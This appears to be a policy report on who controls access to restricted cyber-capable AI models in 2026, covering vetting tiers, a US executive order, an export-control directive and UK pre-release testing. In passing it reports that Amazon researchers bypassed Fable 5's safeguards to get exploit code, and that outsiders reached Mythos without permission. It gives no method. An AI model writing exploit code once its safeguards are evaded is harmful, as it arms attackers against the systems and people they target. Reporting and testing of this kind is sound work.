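| Scheme | Who decides | Who is eligible | What the company checks | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing, April to October 2026 | Anthropic, after talks with US officials | Organisations whose code many others rely on | Likely harm from an attack; from June, security requirements before entry | No appeal described |
| Anthropic's Defense Access, December 2026 | Anthropic | Organisations and individuals who do security work | Identity, type of work, basic account security | No appeal described; anyone refused can reapply after seven days |
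| Anthropic's Red Team Access, December 2026 | Anthropic | Testing firms, in-house teams and government red teams | The above, plus evidence of competence and stricter security | As above |
| Anthropic's Specialized Access, December 2026 | Anthropic together with the US government | Organisations that test critical systems | The above, plus authority to test such systems and a need for this tier | As above |
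| OpenAI's Trusted Access with GPT-5.5, June 2026 | OpenAI | Organisations and individuals who do authorised defensive work | Identity, risk, intended use, benefit to wider security | No appeal described |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, June 2026 | OpenAI | A narrower group with specialised, authorised work | The above, with stronger verification and account controls | No appeal described |

### Whether companies should be choosing

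In April there was hardly anyone but the laboratories to choose who got access. The presidential order that set up an American framework for early access came eight weeks after the Glasswing announcement. Amodei expected open-weight and Chinese models to match Mythos within six to twelve months, so any time spent designing a fair procedure would have shortened the defenders' head start.

A developer also knows its model well and can watch how people use it. RUSI accepts that there are reasonable arguments for vetting experts and controlling the environment they work in. It adds that the practice is older than Mythos. In 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, partly because of worries about disinformation.

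A laboratory can hardly claim the right to choose who gets access on the ground that it keeps its models secure if outsiders can get in anyway. Sixteen days after the Glasswing launch, Fortune reported that a group of users had got into Mythos without permission, reportedly by guessing where it was located. The technology analyst Carmi Levy later warned, in remarks relayed by ComplexDiscovery, that adding hundreds of members would give attackers more targets. OpenAI concedes in the Japanese version of its application form that it does not expect its checks to prevent every misuse. A public body that granted access would face the same problem.

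Choosing well also requires more than knowing the model. Anthropic can judge how well Mythos writes exploits, but it is poorly placed to know which pumping station in Spain would cause the most harm if it failed, which the Spanish authorities presumably do know.

The laboratories also have a financial interest in who gets access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported on 9 June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, and that selective access lets the laboratories make money from models they consider too dangerous to sell openly. Security firms with a restricted model may find flaws and build products that their competitors can't match. RUSI thinks trusted status with the US government could be very valuable to the laboratories when they compete for contracts. Anthropic filed confidentially for a stock market listing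 on 1 June, the day before it expanded Glasswing.

None of this proves favouritism. Amodei has said that withholding Mythos hurt Anthropic commercially, and the company gave its first members a lot of free use. But a company can lose sales to the public while winning loyal customers among those it admits, and outsiders can't check which mattered more while most of the members and all of the refusals stay secret.

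Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Politico in April that it was deeply concerning that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks, according to The Decoder. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, made a similar complaint and called for rules on disclosure and oversight. Foreign governments have a further reason to object, because an American developer also answers to the US government, which has objected to Anthropic expanding access. Since October, a foreign organisation seeking the highest tier has had to pass a review in which Washington takes part and the organisation's own government has no stated role.

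RUSI asks who sets the tiers, on what published criteria, and what recourse there is for those refused access. Anthropic's October rules set out many of the criteria but provided little recourse. The right to reapply after seven days may be enough for a security firm that forgot to attach a certificate, but it doesn't help a government agency if the obstacle is its country's laws. Without independent review, Anthropic is also free to change its published rules, as it did with its reasons for refusal between October and December.

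RUSI also worries that without a common standard, each laboratory has to negotiate with Washington alone and has less power to resist. By that argument, leaving the choice to laboratories gives allies weak protection, even when a laboratory wants to include them.

Amodei does not really defend the arrangement. In February, Rogelberg (2026) reported in *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’* that Amodei did not think AI company leaders, himself included, should be in charge of the technology's future. At the Glasswing launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body of private and public organisations might be the best home for such work in the medium term. Eight months later, Anthropic's own rules still leave decisions about access to the lower tiers to the company, and decisions about the highest to the company and the US government. Anthropic had good reason to hand-pick some 50 organisations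 in April because it needed to move quickly, but that is a poor reason for still having no independent appeal in December.

An independent body would not satisfy every critic. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, argues that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people, and that this attempt is incompatible with a truly democratic approach. On this view, even if partners were chosen more fairly, the same private companies would still decide whether to build such models at all.

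A developer also decides whether to give outsiders access at all. If it kept its best model to itself, only its own staff would have the head start. An allied government would have no programme to apply to, and would depend on whatever testing the developer allowed or whatever the US government chose to pass on.

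## How the US government came to share in the choice

White House officials began objecting to Anthropic's choice of users about three weeks after the company announced Project Glasswing. By late June 2026 they were reportedly approving OpenAI's customers one at a time. Congress passed no law on the subject in those two months. The administration relied mostly on requests, although from 12 June the laboratories knew that the Commerce Department was willing to use export controls against them.

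### The objection to 70 more users

In April Anthropic proposed giving about 70 more organisations access to Mythos Preview, which would have raised the total from about 50 to about 120. The Wall Street Journal reported on 29 April that the White House opposed the plan. Lowenkron and Anderson report in *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House* that an administration official confirmed the opposition the same night.

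The officials' first reason was security, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026), which draws on the Journal's account. Giving more organisations a model creates more chances for someone to steal or misuse it. The worry had some basis, because the outsiders who got into Mythos Preview without permission reportedly did so on the day Anthropic announced it.

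The second reason was that officials feared Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many new users without slowing the model down for the government. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* names David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, among those who thought Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. Anthropic had signed deals for more capacity with Amazon, Google and Broadcom, but it would take time to arrive. Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) quotes the company's reply that "compute is not a constraint".

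Press accounts describe an objection from the White House, not a legal order. The expansion on 2 June followed several weeks of talks with the government and was more than twice as large as the one the White House had opposed five weeks earlier. It is unclear whether officials removed any names from the list or whether the extra time eased their worries about capacity.

### What Executive Order 14409 provides

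Trump signed Executive Order 14409 the same day. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to produce a test for AI models and a procedure for sharing the most capable ones.

The test is a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The agencies set a threshold, and a model that reaches it becomes a covered frontier model. The director of the NSA decides whether a model qualifies after consulting officials including the national cyber director and the head of CISA. Agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer may not know exactly how capable its next model can be before the order applies to it.

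The new order lets an intelligence agency, the NSA, lead the evaluation of commercial AI, which the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls a significant choice. Until then, the main channel had been a civilian agency, NIST. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts that NIST received major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after their release, under earlier agreements with the companies. Under the new order, NIST's director is only one of the officials the lead departments consult. Unlike NIST, the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it may want to use the models whose dangers it evaluates.

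Under the voluntary sharing procedure, a developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. It can also give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "other trusted partners", and work with the government to select those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though many press reports describe them as a review before public release. If a developer plans to give its partners a model on 1 September, the government could have it from 2 August, and the public would get it some time after 1 September. The order sets no limit on how long partners can have the model before the public does. A foreign ministry that is not a partner would have to wait for the public release.

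An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days. In July, AISI estimated the lead over open-weight models at four to seven months. Thirty days is between a seventh and a quarter of that lead, while 90 days would have been between two-fifths and three-quarters.

The stated purpose of choosing partners is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The order does not require the infrastructure to be American, and it neither includes nor excludes foreign governments. An organisation that fails to become a partner cannot sue under the order, because the closing provisions state that the order creates no rights enforceable against the United States.

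The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Just Security, a legal journal, argues that Trump could not lawfully have created such a requirement without a statute anyway, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt. The disclaimer applies only to that section, however, and another provision preserves whatever legal powers departments already have. Ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers to issue the June directive.

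The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme could also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

The government was influencing releases before the new procedure existed. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.6 openly on 26 June and had been showing the model to officials for about a month. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked it to limit the launch, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI began with about 20 companies instead. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected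 the government to approve each customer.

Accounts differ on how much say the government had. OpenAI's public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, says only that the company told the government which partners were taking part. In a memo to employees, its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly wrote that the government was approving access "customer by customer", which would give officials a veto over OpenAI's choices. Axios also describes the government's role as approval, so the public announcement probably understates it.

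Anthropic had chosen to hold back Mythos Preview, but OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 was ready for the public. It reported that Sol, the strongest version, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as many tokens. But in tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit without assembling a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that the model was below the "critical" level in its safety rules and that its safeguards were strong enough for a general release.

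OpenAI said publicly that it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, developers, businesses, cyber defenders and "global partners who need them". It said it had agreed because cooperating looked like the surest way to a broad release within weeks.

OpenAI was right about the timing. Officials approved the general release on 8 July, and it took place the next day, 13 days after the limited launch. An allied government outside the group of 20 therefore waited about two weeks, far less than the 156 days ENISA waited for Mythos Preview.

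Other releases followed a similar course. On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who said the administration was now deciding which companies and other bodies could use the newest models. Four days later, Google announced it had given the government its Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

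### A framework that companies had to memorise

The administration finished the sharing procedure, which officials call the framework, by its 1 August deadline. On 4 August, officials went through the text with companies at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia took part, and the companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). They could not take the document away, and Axios later reported that officials had not let anyone scan or photograph it, so companies were working largely from memory.

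Outsiders know the framework's contents only through unnamed people who were briefed on the meetings. According to Axios, a covered frontier model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a risk to national security. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or the risk, and one person summed up the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean".

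During the 30-day review, models would stay in high-security environments, with limits on which employees could use them and detailed logs of who did. Officials from several offices would take part. They asked companies to submit versions close to the planned release, which makes sense because safeguards and abilities can both change late in development.

The framework does not cover open-weight models and explicitly places no restrictions on them after release, so it does nothing to slow a model like Kimi K3. A person familiar with the discussions told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces", which Chinese developers have no reason to care about.

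In August, nobody outside the process could tell whether a foreign government could become a trusted partner, the question that matters most to other states. The European Union declined to comment to Axios for *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Britain did not respond. Britain has a particular interest in the answer because US officials have reportedly asked developers to hold models back from its testers.

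American companies were not much better informed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described trusted-partner status as one of the most sought-after things in corporate America, though hardly anyone outside the administration understood how to get it. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

### Whether it amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the United States now licenses AI models without admitting it. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), he asks which models the framework covers, who has seen it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

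In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Conner argues that the administration now acts as a licensing authority because it determines what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Several events together created this power. The June directive showed developers what could happen to them, and two weeks later OpenAI accepted limits that it openly disliked. When officials then cleared GPT-5.6 for general release, approval started to look like a normal step.

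Conner mainly fears favouritism. Because the list of trusted partners is secret, a president could give one party's national committee the newest models before an election and keep them from the other's, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor that the president's family had invested in go ahead. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened.

The administration denies that it licenses anything, and a White House official told CNBC that it does not approve private companies' releases. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a White House fact sheet on the order, stresses that the framework is voluntary and repeats the disclaimer. An official defended the secrecy in Axios's *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying the government was not obliged to "broadcast" something to everyone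 just because it was unclassified. On 30 September six developers signed another voluntary commitment with Trump, on independent audits and internal controls. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball took this as a sign that the United States would stay with self-regulation.

The administration is right about the order as written, because a developer can legally stay out of the framework. GPT-5.6 also reached the public quickly. The June directive is weaker evidence than Conner suggests, because the framework did not exist yet and Anthropic could not have been refusing to join it.

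But a request from officials who have just shut down a competitor's product is hard to refuse, and OpenAI's conduct suggests it saw little choice. Conner's description therefore fits the GPT-5.6 launch better than the official description does, but it is a poor fit for open-weight developers and the many smaller companies that the framework seems likely to leave out.

A licensing law would normally include published criteria and let developers challenge decisions in court. Under the informal system, a developer that officials ask to wait has no formal decision to challenge, so in this respect it can be worse off than under a real licence. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and thinks Congress may need to let presidents temporarily restrict a model, provided that they disclose the restriction and that courts and Congress can overrule it. The libertarian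 Cato Institute (2026) also objects to the secrecy, arguing that people outside the process will learn nothing from the evaluations.

### Who in Washington could use Mythos

Different parts of the US government had different levels of access. In February, before Mythos Preview appeared, Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over how the military could use the company's models in classified work. The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Trump told agencies to "immediately cease" using its technology, and Anthropic went to court.

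The ban began to weaken once agencies wanted Mythos Preview. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported on 16 April that agencies had asked the White House budget office whether they could use the model, and that the office had replied that it was looking into the matter. A report three days later said that the NSA already had it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, whose lawyers were arguing in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security. One source told Axios that other parts of the department were using the model too.

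By 29 April the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label, according to Axios. But the next day Hegseth told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement law at George Washington University, told Axios that when the government regulates by contract, the agency that negotiates the contract ends up setting policy for the whole administration. Other agencies then look for exceptions because they don't want to be bound by a failed negotiation.

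Needing a model was not enough to get an agency quick access. CISA received Mythos Preview only around 10 June, at least seven weeks after the NSA, and still had no clear guidance a week later. The order of 2 June had already directed CISA to help other agencies, local authorities and operators such as rural hospitals get covered frontier models where appropriate, even though CISA's own access was still unsettled.

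National security staff had stronger formal backing. On 5 June Trump signed a memorandum directing their agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to staff. A week later the June directive led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, and parts of the NSA lost access to it.

The NSA had been using Mythos. Senator Mark Warner said the agency's director had described the model breaking into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that Mythos had been used in an authorised test of internal networks. DiMolfetta reports that, according to the same official, the agency's red teams lost access to the model because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing. Another person said the agency might still be able to use earlier versions under older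 arrangements.

Staff trusted to attack the country's most secret networks lost a tool because of the programme through which they had received it, despite their clearances and the usefulness of their work. Political favour seems to have mattered more in the spring, when the White House wanted Mythos badly enough to work around the Pentagon's label. By June, access depended on which version an agency had and under what agreement. An allied government that gets a model through a laboratory's own programme depends on the same kind of agreement, but has no president who can order an exception for it.

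## The June 2026 order that cut off every foreign user

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a government directive barred the company from giving foreigners access to either model without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, and the controls lasted 18 days. According to Rozenshtein, the government had never before enforced export controls to limit access to an AI model.

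### Amazon's warning

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's first statement, on the night of the order, mentioned only a few "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". It disclosed on 30 June that the model had also written exploit code.

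Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House, where officials encouraged him to raise it with the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to Fortune (2026). Jassy reached Bessent the same day and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those from other laboratories. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and that officials had not objected.

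When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents of Amazon's report, which she had seen because Anthropic shared it.

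### The deadline and the hour of the shutdown

According to Axios's source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down in a call at 1 p.m. Washington time. That deadline passed nearly three hours before the order arrived by letter. The letter gave no grace period, and Anthropic says the order took effect immediately. Some accounts confuse the call with the order. The law firm HSF Kramer, for example, writes that the Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with its directive.

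Anthropic says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., while Axios puts it at about 5:30 p.m. The time of the shutdown is a little less certain. IsDown (2026), a site that copies companies' service logs, lists Anthropic's suspension notice at 00:50 UTC on 12 June. That is before the letter arrived, so the notice must date from 00:50 UTC on 13 June, which was 8:50 p.m. on 12 June in Washington. Amazon's cloud service told its customers at 9:26 p.m. that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Axios reports that users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Anthropic therefore announced the suspension about three and a half hours after the letter arrived, and some people who used the models through Amazon may have kept access slightly longer.

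### One letter to one company

The order was an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. BIS can send such a letter without publishing a rule or asking for public comments, and has often done so to stop American chip companies from selling to particular customers in China. The letters usually stay secret, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that they often precede broader public restrictions.

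The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, signed the letter to Amodei. Anthropic had to get a licence before exporting the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text that Bloomberg obtained and News Times carried in *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

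The order also covered "deemed exports." If an employer in Seattle shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer, export law can treat this as an export to Canada, even though nothing has crossed the border. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents. A German with a green card could therefore have used Fable 5 under the order, but a German on a temporary work visa could not.

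Lutnick relied on two legal provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

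### Why Americans lost access too

The Commerce Department treated each foreigner's use of Fable 5, which ran on servers, as an export. Blocking internet addresses outside the United States would not have satisfied the order, because an Indian engineer on a work visa could send a request from Ohio. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so any answer to an unidentified user could have been an unlicensed export subject to penalties.

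The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rozenshtein points out that restricting them could have excluded some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, which HSF Kramer presumes was a response to the directive. In June, foreign governments lost access along with everyone in the United States, so American companies and agencies had good reason to press for a quick settlement. If Anthropic can sort users by nationality next time, it could comply with a similar order by cutting off only foreign users.

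### Who kept Mythos Preview

All customers lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic's other models stayed available. Some of the roughly 200 organisations with Mythos Preview kept it, including Cisco and the industrial security firm Dragos, according to *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin adds that ENISA was cut off, though it is unclear whether the agency had started using any version by then.

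The letter's wording could have caused more disruption, because its main sentence refers to "the Mythos or Fable models", which might seem to include the Preview. Elsewhere the letter names only Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, as quoted in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and Anthropic applied it to those two.

Oddly, the order did not cover the Preview, a model that Anthropic itself had kept from the public. Anthropic had chosen the users of both the Preview and Mythos 5, so its choice of users does not explain why officials might have worried less about the Preview.

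### The reversal

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and daily talks followed. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, met Lutnick, while Amodei stayed in the background to reduce friction. More than 125 security leaders, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Vinh Nguyen, a former NSA artificial intelligence officer, signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, according to Fortune (2026).

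On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5, without a licence, to organisations on an attached list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 American institutions, among them companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign employees of Anthropic and the listed institutions, so a French engineer at a listed American company could use Mythos 5 again, but the French government still could not.

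The clearance did not apply to Fable 5, although Fable 5 had stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. This makes some sense, because the government could check who received Mythos 5, whereas Fable 5's protection against misuse depended on the safeguards that Amazon's researchers had bypassed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

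Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious use and work with the government on how it releases current and future models, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). It also promised government testers earlier access to models and safeguards, and a large amount of computing power for their work.

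| Period (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June to the evening of 12 June | Public | A small group of Glasswing partners | About 200 organisations |
| Evening of 12 June to 26 June | No customers | No customers | At least some early users |
| 26 June to 30 June | No customers | Clearance for more than 100 US institutions | At least some early users |
| From 1 July | Public again | Approved US organisations; talks continued about other partners | Not part of the order |

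After the controls were lifted, some foreign partners' access to Mythos 5 still depended on talks between Anthropic and the US government. On 30 June, when Anthropic no longer needed a licence, it said it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to more American and international members of Glasswing.

The Commerce Department can also restrict access again. In the letter of 26 June, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The letter of 30 June allows the department to bring back licensing if Anthropic breaks its commitments or if circumstances change, a condition broad enough to cover almost anything.

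In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, extended the warning to other developers. He told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the president's voluntary framework (S&P Global, 2026).

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Rozenshtein considered the order's legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote on 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Export rules fit a model's weights best, because the weights are the technology itself. But customers never receive the weights, so controlling them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees. The government might instead treat some of a model's answers, such as instructions for attacking a computer, as controlled technology. It is much less clear that merely using a model is an export.

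Mayer Brown doubts that remote use of a model is an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, BIS said that using software remotely in the cloud is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes this as a sign that lawmakers think BIS lacks that power now. The bill is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle doubt about whether an agency already has a power.

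The government's best argument may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. A foreign laboratory could copy some of a model's abilities this way without seeing its weights, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing so. The Harvard Law Review essay responds that the deemed-export rule excludes finished programs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from one to its source code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not turn a model into a controlled release.

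The order's geographical reach is also hard to justify. The military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, yet Lutnick used it to restrict Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials good reason to worry about hostile intelligence services, but finds no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner on that basis. Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. It already covers some cloud services, but it bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

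On 18 June, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department whether it had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 statute requires for emerging technologies (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls*, 2026). Kessler later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because "is informed" letters follow a different process from licence applications. That may answer the question for the regulation, but Lutnick had also relied on the statute.

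Rozenshtein argues that even if the government has this power, it used it without a standard. Nobody outside the administration knew how dangerous a model had to be to face controls, what evidence officials needed or what a company had to do to get the controls lifted. The House members asked about all three. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical thresholds for the models that concern it. Developers would then at least know whether their models met them.

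### The security case and the cost abroad

David Sacks, who previously led AI policy at the White House, defended the order. He said that a highly credible partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown a way past Fable 5's guardrails, and that Amodei had refused when officials asked the company to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He described the danger as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Senior officials told Politico that they had used export controls as a last resort after hours of talks, according to Fortune. Bessent reportedly told Amodei that he was making a bad decision.

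Officials had some reason to act quickly, because Fable 5 was available to hundreds of millions of people and nobody could be sure on 12 June how much further the bypass might reach. Amazon's warning is also harder to dismiss as an attack on a competitor because Amazon stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered. Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, made a more moderate case for intervention in an interview with Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, saying that the risks were real and that models this powerful needed regulation, but that the administration was acting chaotically. He added that the Biden administration had generally exempted emerging technologies from deemed-export rules because of the harm to businesses.

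The two sides disagreed partly because they were judging different things. Anthropic looked at what Amazon's researchers had obtained and found that weaker models could produce it too. Officials looked at the strength of the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that no other model reached Mythos's level, and that any that did would have to go through the administration first. The published evidence supports Anthropic's position on this particular bypass. Anthropic also reports that researchers at CAISI, the body Kessler named when asked who had assessed the risk, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But the officials' worry about the next bypass remains, since Anthropic expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

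A nationality rule was still a poor answer to that worry, because American criminals can misuse a weak safeguard as easily as foreign criminals can. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* suggests that the order singled out foreigners probably because the only legal tool immediately available worked that way, and not because officials wanted to cut Europe off. The sequence on 12 June supports that reading, since officials first demanded that Anthropic withdraw both models altogether, and the export order had that result.

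Allies still had reason to resent the order. In *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026), Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution compares it to the American response to Edward Snowden's surveillance leaks in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. He recalls that President Obama tried to calm Americans by saying that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people elsewhere and sent foreign customers looking for alternatives. Kerry argues that the June order likewise treated allies as adversaries, and undercut the administration's own plan to get the world to adopt American AI. The order also gave governments another argument for the national AI programmes they already wanted. Kerry wants Congress to pass a law that sets up a proper review of advanced models.

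Other critics worried more about the effect on American developers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues in *The Fable Fiasco* that every AI model will have weaknesses that need patching, and asks whether the government now has a kill switch to use whenever somebody reports a weakness. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants the law to set out a transparent process based on technical facts.

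### No ruling from a court

One customer, Legion LegalTech, an American legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington on 23 June to strike down the order. It argued, among other things, that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers. Access returned eight days later and the company dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its lawyers' firm, Spencer Fane. No judge decided whether using a model over the internet is an export.

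Anthropic chose to negotiate with the Commerce Department. It was preparing its stock market listing, and its two newest products were off the market while the dispute lasted. It did fight the Pentagon over separate measures, and in August it won a ruling in which a judge called them "illegal and baseless", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling came about six months after the Pentagon dispute began in February, while talks with the Commerce Department restored Fable 5 in less than three weeks.

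The directive showed that a single private letter can make a deployed model unavailable worldwide in an evening, if the developer obeys. Nobody has tested what would happen if a developer refused. HSF Kramer advises companies that cooperation may bring faster results than a lawsuit. If developers follow that advice, the government may be able to use this power repeatedly without defending it in court.

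## Britain: early testing that rests on permission

When the June directive cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Britain asked Washington for an exemption. *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* (Koopman, 2026) reported on 16 June that White House officials had signalled there was "zero chance" of one. Yet UK AISI had been testing American models before their release for more than two years, and by late July it was testing Mythos 5. That access depended on the developers' goodwill and, as became clear in September, on the White House not objecting.

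### Testing by agreement since 2023

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up the UK AI Security Institute in November 2023. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), it is now a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The leading laboratories have voluntarily let it test their models, but it has no legal power to demand access to them.

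AISI's blog reports that by February 2024 the institute had taken on 23 researchers in about four months and had started testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical staff and had announced an office in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart, which later became CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year the two institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 together before release. AISI has since added partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

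Bloomberg describes the UK AI Security Institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher quoted in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, says it has more overall capacity than CAISI. But several of the institute's staff have reportedly taken time off work because of stress (Koopman, 2026, *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*).

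Developers probably find it easier to cooperate with UK AISI because it has so little power over them. RUSI observes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. A developer that shows UK AISI an unfinished model gets expert criticism without risking a fine or a ban. But if the developer stops sharing, the institute cannot compel it to resume.

### What the institute receives and what it gives back

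Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, including configurations that the public never gets, along with internal security information. The researchers also worked with early safeguards and classifier data while they looked for ways round the safeguards. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, adds that their findings led Anthropic to change its defences.

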